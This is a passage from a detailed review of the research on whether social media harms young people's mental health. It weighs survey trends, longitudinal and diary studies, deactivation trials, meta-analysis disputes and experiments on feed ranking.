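The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), blame smartphones and social media for the rise in young people's distress. The share of US teenagers with a smartphone rose from about a quarter in 2011 to about three quarters in 2015, and most measures of distress began to climb in those years. Distress rose faster among girls, who spend more time than boys on social media and less on games. In 2023, 53% of US high school girls still reported persistent sadness or hopelessness, down from 57% in 2021.

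Twenge and Haidt also argue that a cause specific to the United States, such as the opioid epidemic or school shootings, can't explain a rise in many countries. They and their colleagues examined an international survey of 15-year-olds and found that loneliness at school increased in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018.

Haidt also argues that if most of a girl's classmates spend their evenings on Instagram, she has fewer people to go out with, whether or not she has an account. A study that compares users with non-users would miss this harm because it affects both groups.

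### Other explanations for the rise

The best-known critic of this account is Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects of social media and mostly found no effects, or small and mixed ones. She thinks the correlations that do appear often arise because teenagers who are already struggling use social media more, or differently. She points to other possible causes of distress, including poverty, violence, discrimination and social isolation.

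Part of the rise may come from more screening and better record-keeping. US guidelines in 2011 encouraged doctors to screen teenage girls for depression every year, and in 2015 hospitals adopted new diagnostic codes that made self-harm more visible in their records. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital visits in New Jersey and attributed much of the increase in suicide-related visits to such changes. These changes are a good reason to distrust hospital trends, but they can't explain the rise in deaths. They also don't explain why more teenagers reported sadness in anonymous school surveys, unless teenagers had also become more willing to admit it.

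Suicide trends only partly match the smartphone explanation. The US rate among 10- to 24-year-olds started rising after 2007, several years before most teenagers had smartphones. Teenage suicide didn't rise in the 2010s in several European countries where teenagers had the same apps. Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski compared Facebook's spread with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign that people became unhappier as more of them joined. That study covered people of all ages and only one platform, so it is weak evidence about 13-year-old girls on Instagram.

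The financial crisis of 2008 is another possible cause, but US unemployment fell through most of the 2010s while depression rose, and Australia avoided a recession. There is more evidence for pressure at school. In the World Health Organization's survey of mostly European countries, the share of 15-year-old girls who felt pressured by schoolwork rose from 54% in 2018 to 63% in 2022. That increase came too late to explain the start of the rise in distress, and social media could make homework feel like more of a burden by taking up the evening.

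National trends alone probably can't settle whether social media causes young people's distress. Phones, school, family life and the willingness to talk about depression all changed in the same decade. They changed together in countries that influence one another, so data from 37 countries provide much less evidence than 37 separate experiments would. A simple version of Twenge and Haidt's account doesn't easily explain the recent fall in US depression, since Pew's surveys show no matching fall in teenagers' use of social media. But the apps could still have a steady effect if the fall reflects the end of a temporary rise in distress during the pandemic.

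### Thousands of analyses of the same surveys

Comparing individuals gives researchers far more data, but they also have many more ways to analyze it. If a survey has five measures of well-being and four of technology use, and researchers can decide whether to adjust for each of three other factors, they already have 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 analyses available, all of them defensible. A researcher who expects harm may stop at an analysis that shows it, without intending to mislead.

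In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tested how much such results depend on the researcher's choices, using a method called specification curve analysis. They used three surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers in total, and ran 372 analyses of one survey and more than 20,000 of each of the others. Most of the associations between technology use and well-being were negative but tiny. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In one survey, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being than technology use did, and eating potatoes had a link almost as strong.

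Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that "technology use" lumped social media with television and games, and that averaging over boys and girls hid the group most at risk. Some analyses also adjusted for things that social media might affect, such as closeness to parents, which could remove part of a real effect. In their own 2022 specification curve analysis, they looked at girls and social media separately and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

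Newer British data support them on this point. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues surveyed pupils in Greater Manchester for *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (2025). When the pupils were 12 and a half on average, the correlation between hours on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression was 0.24 for girls and 0.10 for boys.

The two sides also disagree about whether such numbers matter. A correlation of 0.24 explains less than 6% of the variation, but it can still go with a noticeable difference in how many girls have serious symptoms. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve and 10% of girls have symptoms that would worry a clinician. Among girls whose use is one SD above average, about 14% would have such symptoms, compared with about 6% of those one SD below. With a correlation of 0.06, the shares would be 11% and 9%. The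 larger gap would be a serious matter if social media caused it. The comparison with potatoes is a reminder that a correlation this small can come from almost anything, but it doesn't rule out social media as the cause here.

### Following the same teenagers for years

A single survey can't rule out reverse causation, in which depression leads to heavier social media use. Researchers who survey the same people every year can check which came first.

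Even then, they need to separate two kinds of difference. Suppose Anna always uses social media for four hours a day and is always rather unhappy, while Beth uses it for two and is usually cheerful. This between-person difference could come from anything that distinguishes the two girls, such as bullying or money troubles at home. A within-person analysis compares Anna only with herself, to see whether she is unhappier than usual the year after she uses social media more than usual. Her stable circumstances can't explain such a link because they are the same in both years, but a new event, such as her parents' divorce, still could.

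Cheng and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 25,629 pupils, whom they surveyed each autumn from 2021 to 2023. Pupils who generally used social media more also tended to have more symptoms, with between-person correlations of 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys. But when a pupil's use rose above its usual level, their symptoms were no worse a year later. The result was the same when chatting and posting were analysed separately from browsing. For girls, the largest plausible effect was about 0.014 SD per extra daily hour, so three more hours a day would be expected to worsen symptoms by at most about 0.04 SD. Symptoms didn't predict later use either.

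The study can't show that social media doesn't cause mental health problems "at all", although Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), a commentary critical of Haidt, drew that conclusion from it. Girls whose use was unusually high in a given year tended to have more symptoms that year, with a correlation of 0.20 in the first survey that fell to 0.04 by the third. An effect that appears within weeks and is gone a year later would produce that pattern, but so would girls turning to their phones in an unhappy year. The analysis would also miss harm from constant heavy use. If four hours a day had kept Anna miserable since she was 11, her misery would be treated as part of her stable character.

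A study of American children found a different result. UCSF's *Yes Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) describes this within-person study, led by the paediatrician Jason Nagata, which followed nearly 12,000 children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. Increases in social media use came before increases in depressive symptoms, and the reverse wasn't true. Over the three years, average daily use rose from 7 to 73 minutes and depressive symptoms rose by 35%, but these overall rises are weak evidence of cause because both tend to increase as children grow up.

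### Melbourne, and the question of age

The longest recent study with yearly surveys comes from Melbourne. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used data on 1,195 pupils who had joined the study at about age 9. For each year between the ages of 12 and 18, they compared pupils who used social media for more than two hours on a school day with those who used it for less than one, and looked at their mental health a year later. They adjusted for sex, background, sleep, exercise, bullying, parental support, and the previous year's symptoms and social media use. They then used the resulting model to predict every pupil's risk at each level of use, and averaged the predictions.

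Across all ages, the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 pupils, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 9.9. The gap was widest among the youngest. The table shows the extra cases per 100 pupils aged 12 to 13, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| Problem one year later | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| High depressive symptoms | 10.8 (2.7 to 18.9) | 7.2 (0.7 to 13.7) |
| Poor well-being | 10.6 (2.8 to 18.4) | 6.2 (−1.1 to 13.4) |
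| Self-harm | 6.6 (−0.1 to 13.2) | 7.1 (−1.3 to 15.4) |
| High anxiety symptoms | close to zero | 6.5 (0.7 to 12.3) |

The figures imply that the risk of high depressive symptoms rises from about 15% to 26% for girls and from about 6% to 13% for boys. The increase is larger for girls in percentage points but larger for boys in proportion, so the common claim that social media mainly harms girls depends partly on which measure is used. The ranges are also wide enough that the true difference between girls and boys could be zero.

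These effects are much larger than those Cheng and colleagues found at a similar age, most likely because the Melbourne study compares different pupils with each other. Adjusting for last year's depression removes much of the reverse causation, but something unmeasured, such as parents separating, could still increase both screen time and symptoms. The Melbourne study may also detect real harm from steady heavy use, which the Manchester method discards. Nearly four in five participants had missed at least one question or survey, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The 12- and 13-year-olds answered in about 2015 and 2016, before TikTok and when Instagram was only starting to rank its feed.

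A Swedish study suggests that any effect on older teenagers doesn't last. Pedro (2026), in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?*, describes how Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues asked more than 3,000 15-year-olds about their time on social media and measured their mental health five years later. Heavier users had slightly more symptoms at 20, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences already present at 15, such as emotional problems, impulsiveness and family background. The link was no stronger for girls. However, many of the teenagers' habits will have changed long before the second survey.

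Reviews of the research don't fully agree either. Cotton and Gleeson pooled 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and were surprised to find only a very weak link between time on social media and anxiety or depression. A review of 153 longitudinal studies, summarised in epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026), found a consistent link with depression that was strongest in early adolescence. That matches the age pattern in Melbourne and makes the years around 12 the most plausible time for harm, though the size of the harm is uncertain.

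### One hundred days of diaries

Yearly surveys can't detect an effect that comes and goes within a day. Amber van der Wal and colleagues asked 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 to report their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends every day for 100 days. Bernard (2026) reports in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that for almost 60% of the teenagers, days of heavier use were worse on at least two of the other three measures and better on none. For another 13.6%, some measures were better and others worse.

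Because the study compares each teenager's days with one another, stable differences in personality or family can't explain the results. But a bad day at school can lead to an evening on TikTok, and the diaries can't distinguish this from TikTok spoiling the day. Any one teenager's label is also uncertain, because with 100 days of data, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. But chance would produce as many good patterns as bad ones, so it can't explain why bad ones were so much more common.

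Days with more TikTok, YouTube and, to a slightly lesser extent, Instagram use tended to be worse, while days with more WhatsApp or Snapchat use tended to be no different or better. This fits the suspicion that feeds of strangers' videos do more harm than messages from friends. But it could also be that teenagers message their friends on days when they feel close to them and watch videos on days when they feel alone.

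### Why problematic use predicts distress better than hours

Most of these studies ask teenagers to estimate their own hours, and the estimates are poor. Douglas Parry and colleagues found in 2021 that people's estimates of their media use correlated at only about 0.4 with records from their devices. If the errors are random, they shrink real effects, so a true correlation of 0.2 between use and distress would show up as about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the errors could create a correlation where none exists. The review of 153 studies found the strongest links with depression where teenagers or their parents supplied the measures, which suggests that reporting errors inflate some results.

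Total hours on social media also combine activities that may have opposite effects. *Does gender matter?*, a Swedish survey, found that girls who used social media to present themselves to others had more symptoms, while sociable use went with fewer symptoms, particularly among boys. A study of more than 4,000 adolescents in Norway, with an average age of 14, found that comparing oneself with others was the strongest predictor of symptoms among five online behaviours. According to Laws (2026), in *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens*, this comparison accounted for 20% to 26% of the variation in symptoms of depression, social anxiety and generalised anxiety. That is a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5, far higher than studies find for hours. But low self-esteem and unfavourable comparison are common features of depression, so some of this link would exist without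 social media.

Compulsive, or problematic, use also predicts distress better than time spent does. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* reports that US children whose addictive use was high or increasing were more likely than others to have suicidal thoughts and show suicidal behaviour, but total screen time at the start of the study made no difference. HealthDay's *Problematic screen use in early adolescence tied to poor mental health* (2026) reports that among 8,119 US children aged 11 to 12, those with more problematic use of phones and social media had more depressive symptoms a year later.

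The newest study tests whether problematic social media use comes before symptoms of depression and anxiety or after them. Nagata's team followed 11,279 American adolescents through five yearly surveys, starting at an average age of 12, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*. Those with social media accounts rated six signs of addiction, such as failing to cut back or feeling restless offline, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"). During the middle teens, a rise in problematic use tended to come before a rise in depressive symptoms, and vice versa. This pattern was clearer among girls. The team found no such cycle for anxiety.

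As with attention, part of the overlap comes from the questionnaire itself, since one of the six signs is using social media to lift a bad mood. But parents rated the depression, which limits this effect. The average addiction score stayed between 1.86 and 2.10, so most participants rarely had these problems.

If the cycle is real, treating either problem might ease the other. But other research finds that it mostly runs one way. Todorovic (2025), in *Bidirectional associations of problematic social media use and problematic gaming*, reports that problematic social media use followed emotional problems in girls, and hyperactivity and inattention in boys. For these teenagers, problematic use may be an early sign of another problem, which taking away the app would not fix.

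### Teenagers who don't use social media

Adelaide University's *Social media sweet spot for Aussie teens* describes a study of more than 100,000 Australian pupils, published in January 2026, in which moderate users of social media usually did better than both heavy users and non-users. If social media were simply harmful, non-users should have done best. Using data from 2019 to 2022, Ben Singh and colleagues compared pupils' use between 3 and 6 pm on weekdays with eight measures of well-being, such as happiness, worry and perseverance. They defined heavy use as at least 12.5 of the possible 15 hours a week and moderate use as any lesser amount above zero, so the moderate group included some pupils whom most parents would call heavy users.

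According to Scimex's *Is social media bad for teen mental health?*, the link between social media use and well-being changed with age. Among girls, non-users had the highest well-being in years 4 to 6, but moderate users did by the early years of secondary school. Among boys, not using social media was associated with worse well-being from year 7 onwards, and by years 10 to 12 non-users were worse off than the heaviest users. In years 10 to 12, the odds of low well-being for non-users were 3.00 times those of moderate users among boys and 1.79 times among girls. If 10% of moderate users had low well-being, 25% of non-using boys and about 17% of non-using girls would have it.

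There are good reasons why social media might help. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, a review, describes it as a source of both connection, support and purpose and anxiety and unrealistic expectations. A 16-year-old without an account may miss invitations. Orygen's *New data indicates moderation is key to social media use for teens* (2025) reports much the same result from another Australian survey, in which moderate users' well-being was similar to, and often better than, that of light users.

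But Odgers's objection to claims of harm applies equally to this claim of benefit. Although the Australian study ran for several years, it compared pupils' use with their well-being at the same time, so the loneliness could have come first. A 17-year-old boy with no social media is unusual, and he may be offline because he has few friends to follow, is ill or has very strict parents. Even if being left out does make him unhappy, that is partly because his classmates are all online without him, which would change if they left too.

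## What happens when people leave social media or cut down?

A survey can't show whether being offline makes a 17-year-old boy unhappy or his unhappiness keeps him offline. Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly choosing who leaves. In deactivation studies, they pay some users to stay off a platform for a few weeks, then compare their mood with that of other users. Those who leave usually feel slightly better on average. This small gain is hard to interpret because most of them were adults who left individually, while critics of social media worry about teenagers who joined as a group.

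### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial about 20 times as large, run in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. The team recruited 19,857 people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day and 15,585 who used Instagram that much. It randomly assigned 27% of them to the deactivation group, which was offered $150 to stay off the platform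 for six weeks. The control group was offered $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups therefore knew the study involved leaving the platform, so hopes of feeling better are less likely to explain the result.

Most people kept to the agreement. During the last five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15–20% of the deactivation group. Allcott and colleagues scaled up the difference in mood between the groups to allow for people who went back, so that it would estimate the effect of leaving completely. For Facebook, this raised the figure from about 0.052 SD to 0.060 SD.

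The table compares their results with those of the 2018 trial and with the largest and smallest effects they found among earlier trials, which were run by Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues and by Roberto Mosquera and colleagues.

| Trial | People analysed | Extra time off | Improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social media (Lambert) | 140 | 1 week | 0.47 |
| Facebook, 2018 election | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
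| Facebook, 2020 election | 17,802 | 5 weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 election | 13,480 | 5 weeks | 0.041 |
| Facebook (Mosquera) | 151 | 1 week | 0.02 |

The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. On its own, it would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016), but the team tested 61 outcomes, and the result misses their significance threshold after they correct for that number.

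An improvement of 0.060 SD moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect. The magazine Reason concluded that the trial gave little evidence that social media hurts its users.

That is a reasonable reading for the average adult, but young women may differ. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users by age and sex. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Still, critics of Instagram were already most worried about young women.

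People who leave one app may also keep using feeds on others. Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who gave up Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it but about as long on their phones overall, because they used other apps more, including TikTok and YouTube. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it and 9 minutes less on their phones overall. As with the brief US ban on TikTok, the trial could therefore easily miss a harm common to all the apps.

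The timing of the questions may also have hidden part of the effect. Participants got their accounts back on 4 November and had two weeks to answer questions about how they had felt over the previous four weeks. Someone who answered on 18 November was describing two weeks without the app and two weeks with it. But the deactivation group tended to answer early, so this probably didn't matter much.

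Allcott and colleagues also used their data to check the methods that surveys rely on. They ignored the lottery and compared heavier users with lighter ones, then compared the same people at different times. Both methods gave results that differed unpredictably from the trial's, and some had the wrong sign. This casts doubt on surveys that found harm as well as those that found none, although the check involved only adults.

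### Young and distressed people

*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 articles on randomised trials, in which every sample consisted of college students or adults, with an average age of 23. Evidence about teenagers is therefore scarce, and the evidence about young adults is mixed.

*Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some participants to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Those participants' mental health didn't improve, but the vast majority of them went over the limit. This is good evidence that advice to cut down achieves little, but weaker evidence about what would happen if people followed it.

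Results have been more encouraging among young people who were already struggling. In a study of 220 distressed students, Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield asked one group to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. That group's depression and anxiety fell more than the control group's. The students knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may come from expecting to feel better.

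A newer study followed 2,358 heavy users aged 18 to 24 who all had depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports that two years later, 57% of those who had cut down no longer had all four problems, compared with 49% of those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to cut down instead of being assigned to as in a trial, so the study doesn't establish the causal claim in the headline. Some may have cut down because they were already recovering.

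Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a UK government study that tested three social media restrictions with families of 13- to 17-year-olds. According to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, 309 households took part for a month. Some teenagers removed the apps, some had 15 minutes a day for each app, and some had a curfew from 9 pm to 7 am. All three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Removing the apps helped concentration most but also caused the most social and emotional difficulty. The 15-minute limit interrupted conversations, and families were least likely to stick to it. The curfew was the easiest to keep and gave the most consistent improvement in sleep. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the limits.

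Randomised trials with under-18s are still small. In one UK pilot, 82 teenagers either gave up smartphones and social media for three weeks or carried on as usual, and the results were tentative.

### Why the pooled results disagree

In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson published a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 27 experiments. He found an effect of 0.088 standard deviations in the direction of harm, which he couldn't distinguish statistically from zero. The 2018 Facebook trial found an effect of almost the same size, and other researchers cite that trial as evidence of harm. Researchers then disagreed mostly about which experiments the meta-analysis should include.

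Shores of Academia's *Perils of Flawed Meta-Analytic Methodology* objects that Ferguson combined very different things, such as the effect on self-esteem of looking at one's own Instagram for five minutes and the effect of a short break on boredom or irritation. The length of a break could matter a lot, because people who give up a habit may feel worse before they feel better. Suppose people feel 0.1 SD worse in the half of the experiments that last a day, and 0.2 SD better in the half that last several weeks. The average is a gain of 0.05 SD, which is wrong for both lengths of break.

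In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch regrouped the experiments in Ferguson's meta-analysis by length. They concluded that breaks of several weeks clearly improved some aspects of well-being. But they had taken simple averages, in which a trial with 100 people counts as much as one with 1,600. After readers objected, they added weighted averages but warned that these were incorrect, because the calculations used figures from Ferguson that they believed to be wrong. They used those figures because they wanted to show that even Ferguson's own data undermined his conclusion.

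In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, a statistician rejects the word "clearly" and calls the analysis inappropriate. The same statistician also criticises the null reading in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, because an average effect near zero doesn't mean that every effect is near zero. Some breaks could help people while others hurt them. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, also reanalysed Ferguson's experiments because he hadn't examined the length of the break, and they concluded that breaks help.

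Later meta-analyses used narrower criteria and mostly find a benefit. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) pools ten trials with 1,491 people. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pools 35 studies, with 7,160 people, of restrictions that lasted at least 24 hours. On average, depression improved by 0.22 SD, anxiety by 0.19 and well-being by 0.36 (range 0.10 to 0.63). Longer restrictions were associated with larger improvements in depression.

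These averages are several times larger than the effects in the 2020 election trial, where depression improved by 0.039 SD for people who left Facebook and 0.026 SD for people who left Instagram. That trial can't be among the 35 studies, since it had more than four times as many people as all of them together. If every person in the 35 studies and the election trial counted equally, the average improvement in depression would be about 0.07 SD, a third of the 0.22 SD average from the 35 studies alone. Meta-analysts wouldn't normally weight the trials this way if they thought the true effect varied between them, but the calculation shows how much the higher average depends on many small trials.

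Small trials may exaggerate benefits because researchers are more likely to publish them if they find an effect. Their larger effects could also be real, for example because they restricted all social media instead of one app, or recruited students instead of adults of all ages. It is also unclear whether longer trials show larger benefits, since the 2020 trial was longer than most and found one of the smallest effects.

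*Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* also estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate goes well beyond the evidence because it applies results from trials of one to three weeks, mostly with college-aged people, to users everywhere.

### When Facebook came to college

A natural experiment can show what happens when people join. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread to other US colleges in stages. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used answers to a national survey of student health to compare colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that were still waiting. Their method, in its simplest form, is:

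Effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change at colleges still waiting)

Suppose the share of students who felt depressed rose from 20% to 24% at colleges that got Facebook and from 15% to 17% at colleges that didn't have it yet. The method compares the rises of 4 and 2 points, not the starting levels, and the 2-point difference is the estimated effect of Facebook.

This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Permanent differences between colleges don't bias the result, but different trends would. Facebook began at selective colleges, so if life there was becoming more stressful for some other reason just as it arrived, the estimate would wrongly include that added stress as an effect of Facebook.

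Braghieri and colleagues found that access to Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. If 10% of students had been above a clinical cut-off before, a shift of that size would raise that to about 11.6%. The researchers suggest that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

In one way, the study matches the worry about teenagers more closely than any deactivation trial does, because the students were joining Facebook and so were their friends. But Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth as many users as their own trial's population. No recommender system was choosing strangers' videos for the students. Today's feeds could be more harmful, because they supply whatever holds a user's attention, or less harmful, because strangers may be easier to ignore than classmates. The result is good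 evidence that a social network can harm students' mental health, but it can't show how ranking changes that harm.

Studies of broadband make a similar comparison, since fast internet reached some places years before others. In Germany, Marta Golin linked broadband to worse mental health among young women but not young men. In Spain, Esther Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues linked fibre broadband to more hospital cases of mental illness among teenage girls but not boys. The pattern fits the theory that social media is harder on girls. But broadband also brought games, streaming and online shopping, so these studies are weak evidence about social media specifically. *Social Media and Mental Health*, a collaborative review, also lists natural experiments that found no harm.

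### Leaving alone and leaving together

A student might prefer that nobody had TikTok, but still want it as long as her friends have it. If her friends feel the same way, they all keep their accounts because the others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, in which people would pay to keep an app that they would be happier without if it had never existed. When only one person leaves the app in a trial, her friends are still on it, so she may feel lonelier even if she benefits in other ways.

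In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) responds to critics of what he calls the social media hypothesis, the claim that the spread of social media did much to worsen teenagers' mental health. The critics argue that if social media were a major cause, leaving it would help people more than it does in randomized trials. Felton replies that the trials test a different claim.

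The trials measure the effect of quitting, usually after years of use. A girl who started comparing herself with influencers at 12 may keep doing so after deleting Instagram, so quitting wouldn't undo the effect of joining. The trials also last weeks, while teenagers use the apps for years. Longer breaks might help more, though Felton accepts that the benefit might fade as the novelty wears off.

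He puts most weight on the difference between one person leaving and everyone leaving:

Effect of leaving alone = distress if only she quits − distress if nobody quits

Effect of leaving together = distress if everyone quits − distress if nobody quits

Suppose a girl's distress score is 30 when everyone at her school uses social media, 29.5 if only she quits, and 27 if everyone quits. If the standard deviation (SD) is 10 points, an ordinary trial, in which she quits but her friends don't, would find an improvement of 0.05 SD, even though social media raises her distress by 0.3 SD. The trial would miss the other 0.25 SD because that part comes from her friends' use.

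Felton describes several ways social media could still affect a girl who quits. Her friends may show her posts at lunch, and if the apps make them anxious, their mood may affect hers. They may also be online all evening instead of going out, as Haidt argues. News outlets may publish gloomier stories because those spread further on social media. Felton compares the girl to the one person who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, though he stresses that he doesn't think social media is as harmful as tobacco.

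An Indonesian trial tested part of this idea. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports that the polling company and Princeton University recruited 1,502 adults in 30 cities. The researchers asked 399 to give up social media for a month, asked another 701 to do the same with willing adults in their household, and left 402 as a control group. The table shows how much the two groups asked to quit changed compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

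| Measure | Left alone | Left with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

For people who left alone, only the improvement in sleep was statistically significant. For those who left with their household, sleep, anxiety and overall well-being all improved significantly. The household group was much larger, so smaller changes could reach significance, which weakens the apparent support for Felton, who calls the trial suggestive. The two groups' improvements in anxiety were only half a point apart, and depression improved more among people who left alone. SMRC doesn't report a direct test of one group against the other.

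According to Felton, only about a third of the other household members stayed off, which would tend to hide any benefit of leaving together. Families are also a poor substitute for friends here, because a spouse leaving Facebook doesn't free a 40-year-old from the kind of social pressure to stay on that a 14-year-old faces at school.

### What small effects can and can't rule out

The trial effects don't measure how much of the rise in young people's distress social media caused. Between 2008 and 2022, distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD, and leaving Instagram improved mood in that age group by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading the 17% as Instagram's share of the rise, because five weeks away from one app is very different from a whole population adopting it over 15 years.

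Average mood is also the wrong measure for some harms. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch argue that the evidence for direct harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), is overwhelming. A teenager who is blackmailed may suffer terribly, but a month-long trial with adults would almost certainly miss it.

Critics can accept all of this and reply that it explains why the trials don't rule out a large harm, but doesn't show that there is one. Felton agrees, and says he isn't endorsing the whole hypothesis. If the trials can't test the hypothesis, its supporters have to rely on trends and surveys, and researchers ran the trials because those kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that the surveys show almost nothing once researchers allow for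 personality, family and school.

Leaving together could also help people less than leaving alone. If a girl's friends keep her company through the apps, she may lose more when they all leave. Removing content that looks harmful doesn't always help. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid hostile posts from some users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, those users' anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and they felt lonelier. All 664 participants used these sites on computers, so the result may not apply to teenagers on phones, but it is a reason not to assume which way an effect will go.

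The college study may be the critics' best evidence. Students joined Facebook in large numbers along with their friends, which is much closer to what Felton asks for, but the effect was still only 0.085 SD, about the same as when individuals left in 2018. If friends' use did several times as much harm as a person's own, the college effect should probably have been larger. Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that Facebook was far less absorbing in 2005, and that the average includes students who never joined.

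More trials in which individuals leave cannot settle this dispute. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a very large trial that New York University's research centre on social media and politics (CSMaP) is running, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down for two weeks. It should give a more precise average effect and show how the effect varies between countries, but the participants' friends will keep using social media as before.

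A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, will restrict whole year groups instead. The pupils will be aged 12 to 15 and the main outcome is anxiety, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*. The researchers plan to use an app to limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day, with none between 9 pm and 7 am, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The other half will have no limits. WhatsApp and other messaging apps will stay available so that pupils can still make plans.

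This design is closer than any earlier trial to a policy such as Australia's age limit, which applies to everyone under 16 at once. If Felton is right, the pupils should benefit more than people who cut down by themselves. But a null result wouldn't prove him wrong. These pupils will already have used social media, will still have an hour a day, and may have friends in other years who have no limit.

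## Is the ranking to blame, or social media as a whole?

The pupils in the Bradford trial will still get ranked feeds during their hour a day, so the trial can't show whether ranking does any of the harm. Trials in which people leave a platform have the same limitation. Someone who deletes Instagram loses her friends' posts, strangers' videos, the notifications and the ranking all at once, so any of these could be the reason she feels better. If she feels no different, missing her friends may have offset the relief of seeing fewer perfect bodies.

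To test ranking by itself, researchers have to keep people on the app and change only how it chooses posts. Several trials have done this, and none has found that ordinary ranking clearly lowers average well-being. But almost all the evidence comes from adults, and most of the trials were too small to detect an effect as modest as that of leaving the app altogether.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

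Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, report the 2020 trial in which a chronological feed cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, since the usual ranking includes some checks on quality. People's political attitudes and their hostility to the other party didn't detectably change. The researchers designed the trial around an election, and its main results don't cover depression or anxiety.

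Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked about well-being in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

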